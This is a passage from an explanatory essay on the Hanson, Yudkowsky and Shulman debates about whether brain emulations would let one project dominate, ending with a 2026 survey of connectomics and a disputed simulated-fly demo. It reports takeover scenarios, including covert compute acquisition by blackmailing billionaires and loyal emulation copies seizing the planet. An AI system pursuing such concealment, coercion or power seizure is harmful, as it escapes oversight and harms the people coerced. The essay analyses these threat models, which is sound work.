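| Stop tracking currents and voltages within each cell (level 5 to level 4) | 10,000 times |
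| Both | 10,000,000 times |

Engineers could test whether a simplification is safe without having a theory of thought. They could replace the detailed model of one type of cell with a simpler one, run the two versions side by side, and keep the simpler one if they differed by less than the brain's own noise. This is like speeding up an emulator for an old computer by no longer simulating the voltages in its chips. The programmer has to know what the chips do, but doesn't need to know anything about the programs that run on them.

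Hanson's reply therefore answers the objection as Yudkowsky stated it. If dropping chemical detail produced a thousandfold saving, researchers would learn that the detail was unnecessary, but not how to make the mind smarter. But the reply assumes that the first emulation will include more detail than it needs. If level 5 is the coarsest model that works, and a project can only just run it, there is nothing easy to cut.

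The objection is much stronger against savings that require understanding the brain. To replace the emulated visual system with a faster program that does the same job, for example, a team must know what the visual system computes. A team that could do this for every part of the brain would have a designed AI, or something very close to one. This is consistent with Hanson's claim that the easy savings soon run out, since the easy ones mostly come from removing excess physical detail and the hard ones require understanding.

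Yudkowsky also objected that testing shortcuts on a person's emulation would involve torture and murder. Hanson saw nothing obviously wrong with experiments on a willing volunteer. The ethical question affects the timetable, because a project that had to avoid damaging its emulations could try far fewer shortcuts.

Yudkowsky's objection bears on which kind of machine would first become economically important, but it doesn't show that designed AI would arrive before the first emulation. Hanson agreed that an emulation costing more than any human wage would have little direct value. If trimming failed, developers could wait for cheaper computers. The roadmap estimates that the thousandfold gap between levels 5 and 6 would take 11 years to close on the supercomputer trend and 19 on the ordinary-computer trend. The problem Yudkowsky raised could therefore delay cheap emulations by a decade or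 two, which would be decisive only if designed AI was already close.

Trimmed emulations might also work but fail to compete with designed AI. The later essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that even "distilled" emulations, which engineers have reduced to cheaper versions, are unlikely ever to compete with it at cognitive work. If that is right, emulations would have to come well before designed AI to have much economic importance.

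### Neuromorphic AI before emulation

A team that learns what the visual system computes can use that knowledge in an ordinary AI program instead of an emulation. In 2014, the year his book *Superintelligence* came out, Bostrom argued that this would probably happen early. He thought the technology would produce a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind well before anyone could copy a person's beliefs and personality, and that the research would probably lead to neuromorphic AI even earlier.

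The argument depends on neuromorphic AI needing only a few principles that are useful on their own, such as a rule for how neurons learn. An emulation, as Hanson acknowledged, is worth little until it is complete. Researchers with an unfinished emulation may still have valuable knowledge, and the longer they go without a product, the more reason they have to sell that knowledge to AI developers.

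Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, compared emulation to stealing a technology. If an advanced civilization kept its nanotechnology locked up nearby, people might get steadily better at picking locks without gaining any nanotechnology, then acquire all of it at once. Similarly, a working emulation could be an abrupt jump in what machines can do.

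The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that there is a continuum between learning useful principles from the brain and copying it in detail. As people understood the brain better, they could make emulations cheaper, reproduce particular human abilities or improve other kinds of AI. Some of those systems might outperform people in various fields before an emulation was cheap enough to replace a human worker. He agreed that emulation was especially likely to cause a big jump if it happened, but thought the same reasoning made it somewhat unlikely to happen in that form. Grace accepted the continuum but still expected a jump along much of it, wherever copying well produced a large part of the result.

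Christiano described one case in which emulation could still come first, where neuroscientists remain very bad at explaining the brain but scanners and computers become good enough to run a copy. Hanson's "mass of details" would produce this situation. If the brain has few principles that work separately from the rest, partial knowledge of it is little use to an AI developer, and only a complete copy will do. The neuromorphic argument therefore also needs an assumption about the brain, but a much weaker one than Yudkowsky's. It requires only that the brain contain some useful tricks that engineers can use elsewhere, not that there be a compact theory of intelligence.

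The chance that neuromorphic AI comes first also depends on which of the technologies needed for emulation matures last. Hanson suggested in 2008 that the cell models might take longest, but in 2011 he thought computing would probably still be expensive when the scans and cell models were ready. If computing comes last, AI developers could have years to use the scans and cell models before anyone can afford to run a whole brain. If the cell models come last, a project might go from good models to a working emulation fairly quickly, which would leave less time for neuromorphic AI. Even then, the scans might already have revealed useful facts about how the brain is wired.

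AI researchers of the time disagreed sharply about whether emulation would contribute at all. According to Grace's summary, Müller and Bostrom surveyed researchers on which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing them to pick more than one. None of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI picked whole brain emulation, compared with 46 per cent of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities. The question was not about which route would succeed first, and the most cited authors had made their names in AI, the rival field to emulation. Still, their answers show that Yudkowsky was not alone in having low expectations for emulation.

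If neuromorphic AI came first, Yudkowsky would be right that something other than emulation would do so, but he would not have liked the reason. Its builders could borrow methods from the brain without knowing why they work, like someone who gives an aeroplane feathers because birds have them. Bostrom argued that neuromorphic AI would be less safe than other kinds. 80,000 Hours' profile of whole brain emulation cites this as a possible drawback of emulation research, and adds that a successful emulation might not remove the danger either. Emulations could be less intelligent than some other form of AI, and if people then built that too, the world would have to get through two dangerous transitions.

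## Whether emulations would let one project pull ahead

Hanson and Shulman both expected that if emulation came first and engineers could make it cheap, emulations would do skilled work and change the world within a few years. They disagreed about whether rivals could catch up with the leading project in time.

### Hanson's sequence of events

In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson wrote that exclusive rights to an emulation costing less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars, so even an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success might be worth a trillion dollars to society. Nobody would spend that much on one, because investors capture only a small part of the social benefit and have trouble telling serious projects from crazy ones. Once such an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, he expected dozens of groups to try.

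Most projects would fail within a decade, since few investors tolerate losses for longer, and later projects would learn from the failures. Eventually one group would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative. Hanson expected its lead to be limited to about a year, for two reasons. News of the success would attract enormous investment, even if the emulation was still very expensive. And if there are few ways to emulate a brain, competitors would already be using roughly the right method and would not have to start again.

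His own odds make this less secure. If fifty groups each have an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent, but the chance that two or more succeed is only about 9 per cent. So if any group succeeds, it will probably be the only one in that round. The chances would not be independent in practice, and a group that failed for lack of money could recover quickly once investors saw that emulation works. But a group that failed because it lacked some knowledge would have to rediscover it or get it from the leader. The one-year figure therefore depends less on how many groups are trying than on how much one project's discoveries leak to the others.

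When the leader turned to cutting costs, Hanson expected a few key insights to bring large savings, but he thought most of the gains would come from many small improvements. Small improvements tend to keep competitors close together, because a team can miss any one of them without falling far behind. Hanson thought some project would start selling emulations once they cost substantially less than the wages of a profession whose members it could scan. Selling would increase the risk of leaks, but the revenue would be irresistible. Regulators and customers might take months or years to adjust. The first team to make an emulation, the first to sell one, and the first to reach much lower costs might be different teams.

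Cheap emulations would then speed up the whole economy. Companies could build as many workers as they needed, run the fastest ones on the most urgent projects, and set them to improving computer chips. Hanson expected growth to settle at a much faster rate, with emulations and their owners dominating the economy but no single owner dominating the rest. He wrote that this would hold "in the absence of a strong world government or a powerful cartel".

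He thought that emulations would cause much more inequality than computers had, that the leading company's owners might gain trillions of dollars, and that a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. He denied only that the leader would get far enough ahead to take over the world.

### How much rivals could copy

Hanson based his belief in leakage on history. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a June 2008 post, he argued that first movers had gained less with each great jump in growth. Early humans displaced their relatives partly because a chimpanzee could not acquire a human's improved brain. Farming could spread by imitation as well as conquest. By the Industrial Revolution, Western Europe was so interconnected that Britain gained little on its neighbours, although the region pulled ahead of outsiders.

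Shulman answered that companies often keep technical secrets for months, and that armed forces have kept some for much longer when the people involved believed in the cause. The Manhattan Project had trouble keeping secrets from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism, but it was more successful against the Nazis. Hanson replied that he had never said secrets are impossible, only that human projects leak far more than humans leaked to chimpanzees. That is surely true, but a project that could copy its own engineers might need only a few months of secrecy, far less than the millions of years humans have stayed ahead of chimpanzees.

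Hanson's other work is also consistent with secrecy. In IEEE Spectrum, he assumed that strong security would prevent people from pirating trained emulations. The same security could protect a project that had not yet sold anything. Methods are harder to protect than files because an engineer who changes jobs takes them along. But if most of a project's engineers were emulations on its own computers, few of them could leave.

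### Copies of the project's own engineers

In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, published the same day as Hanson's post, Shulman (2008) looked more closely at the point when an emulation first costs less to run than the salary it could earn. Until then, the project has relied on perhaps thousands of human researchers of very uneven ability. After that, it can scan its best engineers and run as many copies as its computers can hold. Each copy already knows the project's design, can run faster than a person, and can learn an unfamiliar field quickly. The project can then duplicate that copy along with everything it has learned.

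Rivals at this point are still recruiting people, but good ones are scarce and newcomers need time to learn the work. Shulman argued that the leader no longer has this problem because its emulations can do the engineering, so it is short of computing hardware rather than human expertise. He had found a real gap in Hanson's scenario. Hanson had described the cost-cutting stage as though the project's staff would stay much the same after its emulation worked. In his scenario, fast emulations improve emulation technology only later, once many companies have them.

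### Shulman's model

Shulman described the feedback with three quantities. The stock of research, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving the design. The hardware, h, is the amount of computing the project has. The efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Efficiency depends on s, because research improves the design. The number of emulated researchers at work is h times e(s), and each of them adds one researcher-year per year:

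ds/dt = h·e(s)

Research makes emulations more efficient, so the same computers can run more researchers, who do more research.

Shulman gave no figures, so these are illustrative. Suppose that a thousand people have worked for ten years, making s 10,000 researcher-years, and that efficiency is proportional to s, so doubling the research halves the hardware needed to run an emulation. If the project has enough hardware for 1,000 emulated researchers, they initially add research at 10 per cent of the stock per year. Continuous growth at that rate doubles the stock in (ln 2)/0.1 = 6.9 years. With enough hardware for 1,000,000 emulated researchers, growth is a thousand times faster and the stock doubles in 2.5 days.

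The amount of hardware sets the speed at which all this happens. Whether growth slows down, stays steady or accelerates depends on how efficiency responds to research. The table shows how long the first three doublings of the research stock take under different assumptions:

| How efficiency responds to research | Starting with 1,000 emulated researchers | Starting with 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the square root of s | 8.3, 11.7 and 16.6 years | 3.0, 4.3 and 6.1 days |
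| Proportional to s | 6.9, 6.9 and 6.9 years | 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5 days |
| Proportional to the square of s | 5.0, 2.5 and 1.25 years | 1.8, 0.9 and 0.5 days |

Under the square-root assumption, growth slows however much hardware the project has. Under the square assumption, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the stock would become infinite after ten years, or after 3.7 days with the larger workforce. The assumption would have to fail before then.

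Steady doubling requires e to be proportional to s, whatever the value of h. The constant of proportionality has to change with h only if the doublings must also come at a particular pace. Shulman blurred the difference between steady growth and growth at a given pace when he wrote that steady doubling requires e to be a very specific function of s, and a different function for each value of h. He added that ten times as much hardware would produce an immediate explosion. In his equation, it would shorten a doubling time of 6.9 years to about eight months, but growth would still be steady. One reader of the post was unsure how to interpret the passage and asked for someone to explain it with equations.

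If the easy savings soon run out, as Hanson expected, e will rise steeply and then flatten. More hardware would get the leader to that plateau sooner but would not raise it. Suppose e stays proportional to s until emulations are a thousand times cheaper. A project starting with 1,000 emulated researchers would need 69 years to reach that point, while one starting with 1,000,000 would need 25 days. So even if returns diminish later, there could be a huge burst at the start, which may be enough for the leader to pull ahead.

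The model exaggerates the burst, though, because it treats a million researchers working for a day as equal to a thousand working for a thousand days. Yudkowsky wrote in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. Large groups duplicate effort, and some steps must wait for the results of other steps. Copies of one engineer may do worse than a varied team, since they will tend to have the same ideas and overlook the same mistakes.

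Suppose that research output grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, so that a thousandfold increase in staff raises output about 32 times. If efficiency is still proportional to research, the project with a million emulated researchers takes about three months to double its stock of research for the first time. After a year, its emulations cost about a seventh as much. In Shulman's original model, a year has room for 144 doublings. A sevenfold cost reduction would be an excellent result for a company, but not obviously enough to let it rule the world. The square root is only an illustration, but using the model to predict a takeoff requires knowing how well the research divides among many workers.

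The model also leaves out rivals. A rival with the same hardware and knowledge would follow the same curve, so the gap between them depends on how long the leader is the only one with emulated engineers. The equation would also apply to any software that can do research, not just brain emulations. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the same possibility for AI systems that do AI research, with hardware held constant. Sceptics of that idea expect the physical work of developing and producing hardware to become the bottleneck.

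### Hardware for a million engineers

If an emulation costs $100,000 a year to run, roughly a skilled salary, a million of them would cost $100 billion a year. Hanson guessed in IEEE Spectrum that the first machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands or less. At $5,000 each, a million copies would cost $5 billion. The size of the leader's new workforce therefore depends heavily on how far prices fall before rivals also have emulations.

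Shulman suggested several ways to get the hardware. A government could give the project a large share of the country's server farms. A company acting alone could have its emulations produce music, games and books, and sell them online without saying who had made them. It could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives, and persuade or blackmail them into providing computing power. Only the government plan seems enough to cover the larger sums. A company selling billions of dollars' worth of work with no named creators would attract attention, and every billionaire who refused to help would know about the emulations.

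Miller's "Billion Dollar Bots" describes a world in which people learn much earlier that emulation is possible. Better hardware can make up for worse software, so Miller expected someone to build the first emulation for prestige while it was still extremely expensive. A group with $300 million could rent idle computers, which might give it about $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours. The emulation might think at a tenth of human speed. It would be useless as a worker, but everyone would expect falling computer prices to make emulations cheap eventually. Miller thought governments would spend trillions of dollars in the meantime.

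In that world the first success does not give the leader a million engineers, and rivals have years of warning. This undermines Shulman's account of how one project gets ahead, but Miller did not conclude that the outcome would be safe or evenly balanced. He feared a prisoner's dilemma between the American and Chinese militaries. Each would prefer that everyone go slowly and carefully, but would do better by rushing, whatever the other did.

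The cost of the first emulation depends on which technology arrives last. If it is powerful enough computers, researchers will probably run an emulation as soon as anyone can barely afford one, as Miller supposed. If researchers are still working on models of the brain's cells, computers may be cheap and plentiful by the time they finish. The first working emulation could then be cheap enough to copy immediately, which is the case that best suits Shulman's argument.

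### The opportunity-cost dispute

Hanson said Shulman's argument was confused about basic economics. He argued that a company that is good at making emulations earns profits, but those profits do not make it better than others at finding the next improvement, and anyone else with money can also invest in research. Yudkowsky objected that the company with the cheapest emulations would get the cheapest research done. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of a resource.

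Suppose a company can run an emulated engineer for $20,000 a year and rent it to customers for $100,000. If the company uses the engineer for its own research, it gives up $100,000 in rent, so the engineer costs it as much as a customer would pay. Yudkowsky answered that the leader gets its emulations "wholesale instead of retail" and that this advantage compounds. Hanson replied that if buying wholesale from yourself were an advantage, firms would join large cooperatives and supply one another. In practice, conglomerates are usually less efficient than the smaller firms they could be broken into.

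Hanson was right that a low running cost does not by itself make the leader's research cheap. But the market rent is a good measure of the cost of keeping emulations for research only while the company supplies a few engineers. If it tried to rent out a million at once, rents would fall steeply, and the income it gave up by keeping the last of them might be little more than their running cost. A company that keeps all its emulations loses revenue, but it also denies their labour to its rivals.

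Shulman expected the leader to accept that loss for a while, because as long as it alone knows how to make cheap emulations, it gets far more research out of each dollar than its rivals. Once it sells the technology, it will probably lose control of the design, because intellectual property is hard to protect, and competition will reduce its profits. Keeping the secret while improving the product could therefore make the company much more valuable. Yudkowsky pointed out that many information companies keep their source code private and sell services based on it. If an emulation company could do the same, it would earn revenue while keeping its design secret, and the early sales Hanson expected would not guarantee leaks.

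Miller argued that higher earnings might not give a firm a financial advantage over its rival. Suppose firm A has a cheap design and firm B an expensive one, and B needs a lot of time and capital to catch up. B can still raise all the money it wants if investors expect it to make a profit in the long run, even after counting opportunity costs. Shulman replied that this works only if contracts and property rights are secure. Investors would have to believe that no government would seize the firm. A firm that borrowed to pay for an intelligence explosion might also become too powerful for any court to make it repay.

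If Miller is right, having more money gives no advantage, but Shulman's main claim was about labour. B can offer higher salaries, but it can't hire a hundred thousand experienced emulation engineers within a month at any salary. B's money would help much more if it could buy A's knowledge, for example by hiring one of A's human staff. The economic argument therefore depends on whether A's design leaks. If B can get the design quickly, it can rent hardware and run engineers of its own. If it can't, investors may decide that it will never catch up and decline to fund it.

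### Whether copies would stick together

Hanson had made an exception for powerful cartels, and Shulman thought emulations would make cartels easy to form. Members of an ordinary cartel have different interests and are tempted to cheat. An emulation project could choose a few capable people who believed in its aims and make millions of copies of them, all of which would start with those aims. Shulman wrote that this offered "an utterly unprecedented combination of cohesion and scale".

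Hanson objected that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He expected a profit-seeking project to choose people to emulate for their sanity and earning power, and thought such people were unlikely to be fanatically loyal. Shulman doubted that profit would be the main aim. He added that a project could test its copies exhaustively, regularly reset them to a saved state, and have earlier versions check how learning had affected the values of later ones.

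Twins have lived separate lives since birth, so they are a poor guide to copies made yesterday but a better one to copies that have been apart for years. Fast emulations would reach that point quickly, since a year of separate experience takes less than nine hours at a thousand times human speed. Returning a copy to its saved state undoes the drift but also erases what it has learned, so the project must lose some expertise to preserve loyalty. It could limit the loss by having copies write down their results first. The cartel would also need to hold together only until its lead was secure.

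Copies with identical aims may still have conflicting interests. If a selfish person makes two copies of himself, each copy wants the money for itself. A project would have to choose people who care more about some shared result than about their own position, which would leave it fewer candidates than choosing for talent alone. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, a later paper by Shulman, argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. If so, close cooperation between copies could emerge even from Hanson's competitive market, without any founder planning it.

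Hanson's market also requires considerable control over copies, since obsolete emulations must accept eviction from their hardware. Shulman argued that the same control would help a project that wanted to rule.

### Seizure by a state

Shulman doubted that governments would leave these decisions to companies. In Hanson's own scenario, emulations would eventually push wages below what a human needs to live on, and Shulman added that they would overturn the military balance. He thought any American or Chinese president who understood this would nationalize the project. He thought a government would be more likely to let private citizens own nuclear missiles than to knowingly leave emulation in private hands. In his most extreme scenario, copies of carefully chosen loyalists run a state's robots and weapons, rapidly improve themselves and take control of the planet.

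Hanson answered that emulations, unlike nuclear weapons, have uses other than war. Like most new technology, they would displace competitors by lowering costs, and firms and nations would adopt them for profit. He accused Shulman of assuming that everyone would fight a total war because they expected one, and said that wars are rare and becoming rarer. Miller replied that war is rare mostly because it is unprofitable, and that emulations might change that. Shulman thought peace was possible but would require treaties backed by inspections, or trust in the leading developer.

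Nationalization would reduce the number of competitors within a country, but not necessarily worldwide. If the United States and China each seized a leading project, two states would be competing where there had been dozens of companies. The state projects would probably have more hardware and keep their secrets better, so any lead would be larger and last longer. Shulman asked Hanson how likely a secret government project with a six-month lead was to gain control of the world. Hanson did not give a number, but replied that the methods of control they had discussed were nowhere near enough to produce a totalitarian world regime.

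### What a one-year lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on how fast the leader is growing. At the slower end of Hanson's range for the new economy, output doubles every month. If the leader alone grew at that rate, it would be 64 times as large after six months and 4,096 times as large after a year. With weekly doubling, it would be about 4.5 million billion times as large after a year, which no real company could achieve.

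Whether growing by a factor of 4,096 brings control depends on how much the leading project produces at the start. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson put the world economy at about $50 trillion a year. A project producing $1 billion a year would grow to $4.1 trillion, or 8 per cent of that, while one that began at $10 billion would reach $41 trillion, or 82 per cent. Either way, a year alone at Hanson's growth rate would be a much greater advantage than his phrase "much more than a year ahead" suggests.

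Hanson's best reply is that the leader cannot grow that fast alone. His doubling time was an estimate for a whole economy in which emulations were already common. A single project would still need chips, electricity and buildings from suppliers working at the old pace. It could speed them up by selling them emulations, but then the growth would spread beyond the project. This reply is good for physical output but weaker for software improvements, which need no new factories. That is why Shulman held hardware fixed in his model.

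The leader's one-year lead might also run out before the fast growth begins. Hanson calculated that if the transition was as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would take up to three years to go from the first noticeable change to doubling annually. It might then grow a millionfold in two more years. A one-year lead gives a twofold advantage when the economy doubles annually, but an average of about a thousandfold over the next two years. Hanson's figure for the lead refers to the first working emulation, which might be too expensive to have much effect for some time. If so, rivals could catch up while the lead still gave little advantage.

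Leads may also get shorter as growth gets faster. In *Outside View of Singularity* Hanson considered the case in which a first mover's advantage lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time. With today's doubling time of about 15 years, a one-year lead is a fifteenth of a doubling, or just under 5 per cent growth. If the economy doubled every month, the equivalent lead would be two days. Rivals that already had fast emulations might be able to copy an innovation in that time, while those without them would still be hiring and retraining people at human speed.

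The historical pattern only partly supports Hanson. One of his explanations for the shrinking gains of first movers was that each doubling of the economy had come to contain fewer generations, which he acknowledged was sensitive to changes in generation times. Emulations would shorten those times enormously, because producing a new adult worker would take only as long as copying a file. His other explanations, better information sharing and greater interdependence, still apply, but a project that kept its emulations secret would be trying to avoid both.

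Hanson therefore has to assume that rivals get cheap emulations very soon after the leader does, or that the leader cannot do much with them alone. Either assumption could be true. But the claim that there are few ways to emulate a brain does not establish either one, because it concerns the time between one project's first working emulation and the next project's. The time between the first and second projects to have emulated engineers cheap enough to copy in large numbers matters more for power.

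### Researchers running on their own computers

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* Yudkowsky wrote an equation about uploaded researchers that looks like support for Shulman. He began with Moore's law, which he treated as a doubling of computer speed every eighteen months. In suitable units, speed after time t is e^t, where e is now the mathematical constant of about 2.718 rather than Shulman's efficiency. Yudkowsky supposed that this progress really depends on how much time researchers spend thinking and experimenting, which he called y. If the researchers run on the chips they design, the speed of the chips determines how quickly y increases:

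dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant that depends on the starting point. As t approaches C, y goes to infinity, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If speed rose in steps, the first doubling would take eighteen months. The researchers would then think twice as fast, so they would do the next eighteen months of work in nine calendar months and the following eighteen in four and a half. The infinite series would take three years. In the equation, speed rises continuously, which shortens this to about 26 months.

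Physical limits would prevent infinite speed. Yudkowsky also considered a period in which chips stop improving until researchers have done ten more years of work. If eight doublings had already made the researchers 256 times faster, they would finish that work in two weeks.

He used the example to distinguish researchers who run on computers from researchers who only use them. He guessed that if Intel's human engineers received computers from ten years in the future, they might shorten the doubling time from eighteen months to seventeen. Emulated engineers who received chips six doublings ahead would work 64 times as fast. He said the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic", and thought it avoided the interesting part of an intelligence explosion because the researchers became faster without becoming smarter. Hanson said the model was extremely stark and left out items that even the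 simplest standard growth models usually include.

The equation describes the speed of progress but doesn't show whether one project would pull ahead. In Yudkowsky's scenario, everyone runs on the improving chips, including the customers who buy them and the investors who pay for the factories, so nobody gains on anybody else. One group could pull ahead if it were the only one with the fast chips, but thousands of competing companies could also follow the same curve together.

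## Where brain emulation stands in 2026

The emulated engineers in these arguments are still a long way off. Nobody has yet emulated the brain of any animal, even a worm with 300 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews what has changed since the 2008 roadmap and estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

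Those people need to map how neurons connect, record what the neurons do, and combine both kinds of data in a working model. The table shows how far mapping and recording had come by September 2025 in the five species the review covers:

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 (whole body) | About ten, from different animals | About 150 |
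| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | About 80,000, once a second |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Most of the brain's volume, but without separating every cell |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Up to 1 million, twice a second |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | About 100 from one probe, during surgery |

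### Wiring maps

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first one in 1986, for the roundworm *C. elegans*. They spent fifteen years tracing neurons by hand on printed micrographs, and combined images of several worms into one map.

The first complete map of an adult fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses, came from the FlyWire project in 2024. Software traced the neurons, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes, or about 19 minutes per neuron. In a 2018 trial on the same kind of brain, each neuron took 11.2 hours.

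Two maps published in 2026 add the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The first, *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, appeared in Nature on 8 June, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. The paper reports that most of the influence on the neurons driving a body part comes from sensors in that same part. A model of the brain alone therefore leaves out much of what produces a fly's movements. The second map covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, about 166,000 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced it on 3 September as the largest brain map to date.

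Work on mammals is much further behind. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The team had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same mouse while it was awake, so other researchers can compare wiring with activity. But software found most of the synapses, and by January 2025 people had checked and cleaned only about 1,700 of the long output fibres. The human sample, which surgeons removed while treating epilepsy, holds about 16,000 cells. Its first release included 104 cells that people had fully checked, which took more than three and a half hours per cell.

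### Recording what neurons do

Recordings supply numbers that a wiring map lacks, and they let researchers test whether a finished model behaves like the original. No team has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while telling the cells apart.

Researchers have come closest to fully recording a brain's activity in the zebrafish larva, because it is transparent. They give its neurons a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron is active. The glow changes slowly, and imaging in zebrafish is about a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons. Newer proteins respond directly to voltage. One team used them to image a quarter to a third of a larva's brain 200 times a second, but has shown data from only one fish.

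Mouse brains scatter light, so microscopes cannot pick out single cells more than about 1 to 1.5 millimetres down. Zanichelli and colleagues think this rules out recording from a whole mammal brain for the foreseeable future. Mapping does not have this limit, because preserved tissue can stay under a microscope as long as needed. If Zanichelli and colleagues are right, anyone emulating a mouse or a person will have to infer what most neurons do from how they look. The 2008 roadmap did not settle whether this is possible, and it is still unknown.

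### Why a wiring map is not enough

A connectome can be written as a table whose entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that these counts leave out how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, and the electrical properties of the receiving cell. Electron microscopes also show very little of the chemistry, such as which receptors a synapse has.

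Recording the neurons does not fully solve this, because different settings can produce the same activity. Suppose one model neuron receives twice as much current as another but needs twice as much to fire. The two will fire at the same moments. If a hormone then lowers both thresholds by the same amount, they will start to behave differently, and a researcher who had only recorded their earlier activity could not have known which model was right. To tell such models apart, researchers have to interfere with neurons, for example by switching them on with light, and measure what happens elsewhere.

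One group measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance from any synapse. This is probably a large part of why the 1986 map of the worm's wiring has not led to an emulation. Another part is lack of effort. The volunteer project OpenWorm has worked on the problem since 2011 with scattered data, and the tools for recording and interfering with neurons on a large scale are recent. The most complete model so far, BAAIWorm (2024), has 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and reproduces one behaviour, a zigzag crawl towards a chemical.

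The best evidence that wiring tells researchers a lot comes from the fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 neurons from the FlyWire map. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the charge, and fires if it reaches a threshold. All the neurons have identical properties, and the strength of a connection is simply

w_ij = W × A_ij

where A_ij is positive if neuron j excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. W is the same for every synapse in the brain and is the only number the team fitted. They set it so that stimulating sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum.

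With nothing else tuned, the model agreed with experiments on 91 per cent of 164 predictions, such as which neurons respond to a taste and whether silencing a neuron stops a behaviour. That is impressive for such a crude model, but the figure is based mainly on two well-studied circuits, those for feeding and cleaning the antennae. The model's neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, and they do not learn.

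The same method may work less well in people. Fly brains are wired very similarly from one fly to the next, and that wiring determines most of what they do, but Mineault notes that learning shapes much more of what the mammalian cortex does. Copying a particular person would require the details that experience has changed.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that a complete emulated brain controlled the body.

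Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes a combination of published parts: Shiu's brain model, another group's model of the fly's motion vision, and a simulated body with 87 joints. Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 review, is now Eon's head of engineering.

The program repeats a loop every 15 milliseconds. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. The program then reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into simple instructions such as "turn" or "go faster". Separate controllers, trained to walk by imitating real flies, move the legs. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body.

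The brain model had some influence on when the fly fed, groomed and turned, but it did not generate its walking movements. The visual neurons were active but had no substantial effect on behaviour, and Eon Systems called their activity "decorative". The team had not yet connected the escape response to the body. Hunger, hormones and learning were largely missing.

Two weeks later Bing Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues posted a reply. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body, trained the connection between them by trial and error, and got the fly to walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes several neuroscientists who concluded that a simulated fly's walking is no evidence that its brain model is accurate, since a model of a worm's nervous system can make the fly's body walk too. Srinivas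 Turaga of the Janelia research campus said that a random network might do as well, and that Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to tell. Shiu agreed that the result was not "a full blown copy of a fly".

The Transmitter also reports that Eon joined its parts with the same kind of trial-and-error training, but the company describes hand-set connections and imitation. The criticism of the walking holds under either account. It is weaker for the feeding and grooming, because Shiu's model had already predicted parts of those circuits without a body or any such training. A fair test would keep Eon's body and controllers, shuffle the brain's wiring, and see which behaviours disappear.

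The release of the male fly map in September set off another wave of demonstrations, in which fly brains supposedly played video games and traded cryptocurrency. Mineault looked at those whose code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". In one, a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its developer said that it had learned a single track and could not play others. In other projects, the skill came from a flexible learning program added on top of the connectome.

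### Computers, costs and the size of the job

Computing power is no longer the obvious obstacle. In 2021 a Japanese team simulated a human-sized cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, at 1/578 of real speed. The later Digital Twin Brain project simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. Both used estimated wiring because no human connectome exists, so they tested computers more than brain models. Models of cortex with more biological detail are much smaller. The Blue Brain Project's recent model of rat cortex has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, and its researchers used software to estimate the connections from which cells lay close together.

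Memory is now a tighter limit than processing speed for emulating mammal brains, the reverse of what Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10^14 operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single current AI chip is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, and splitting the model across several chips means moving a lot of data between them.

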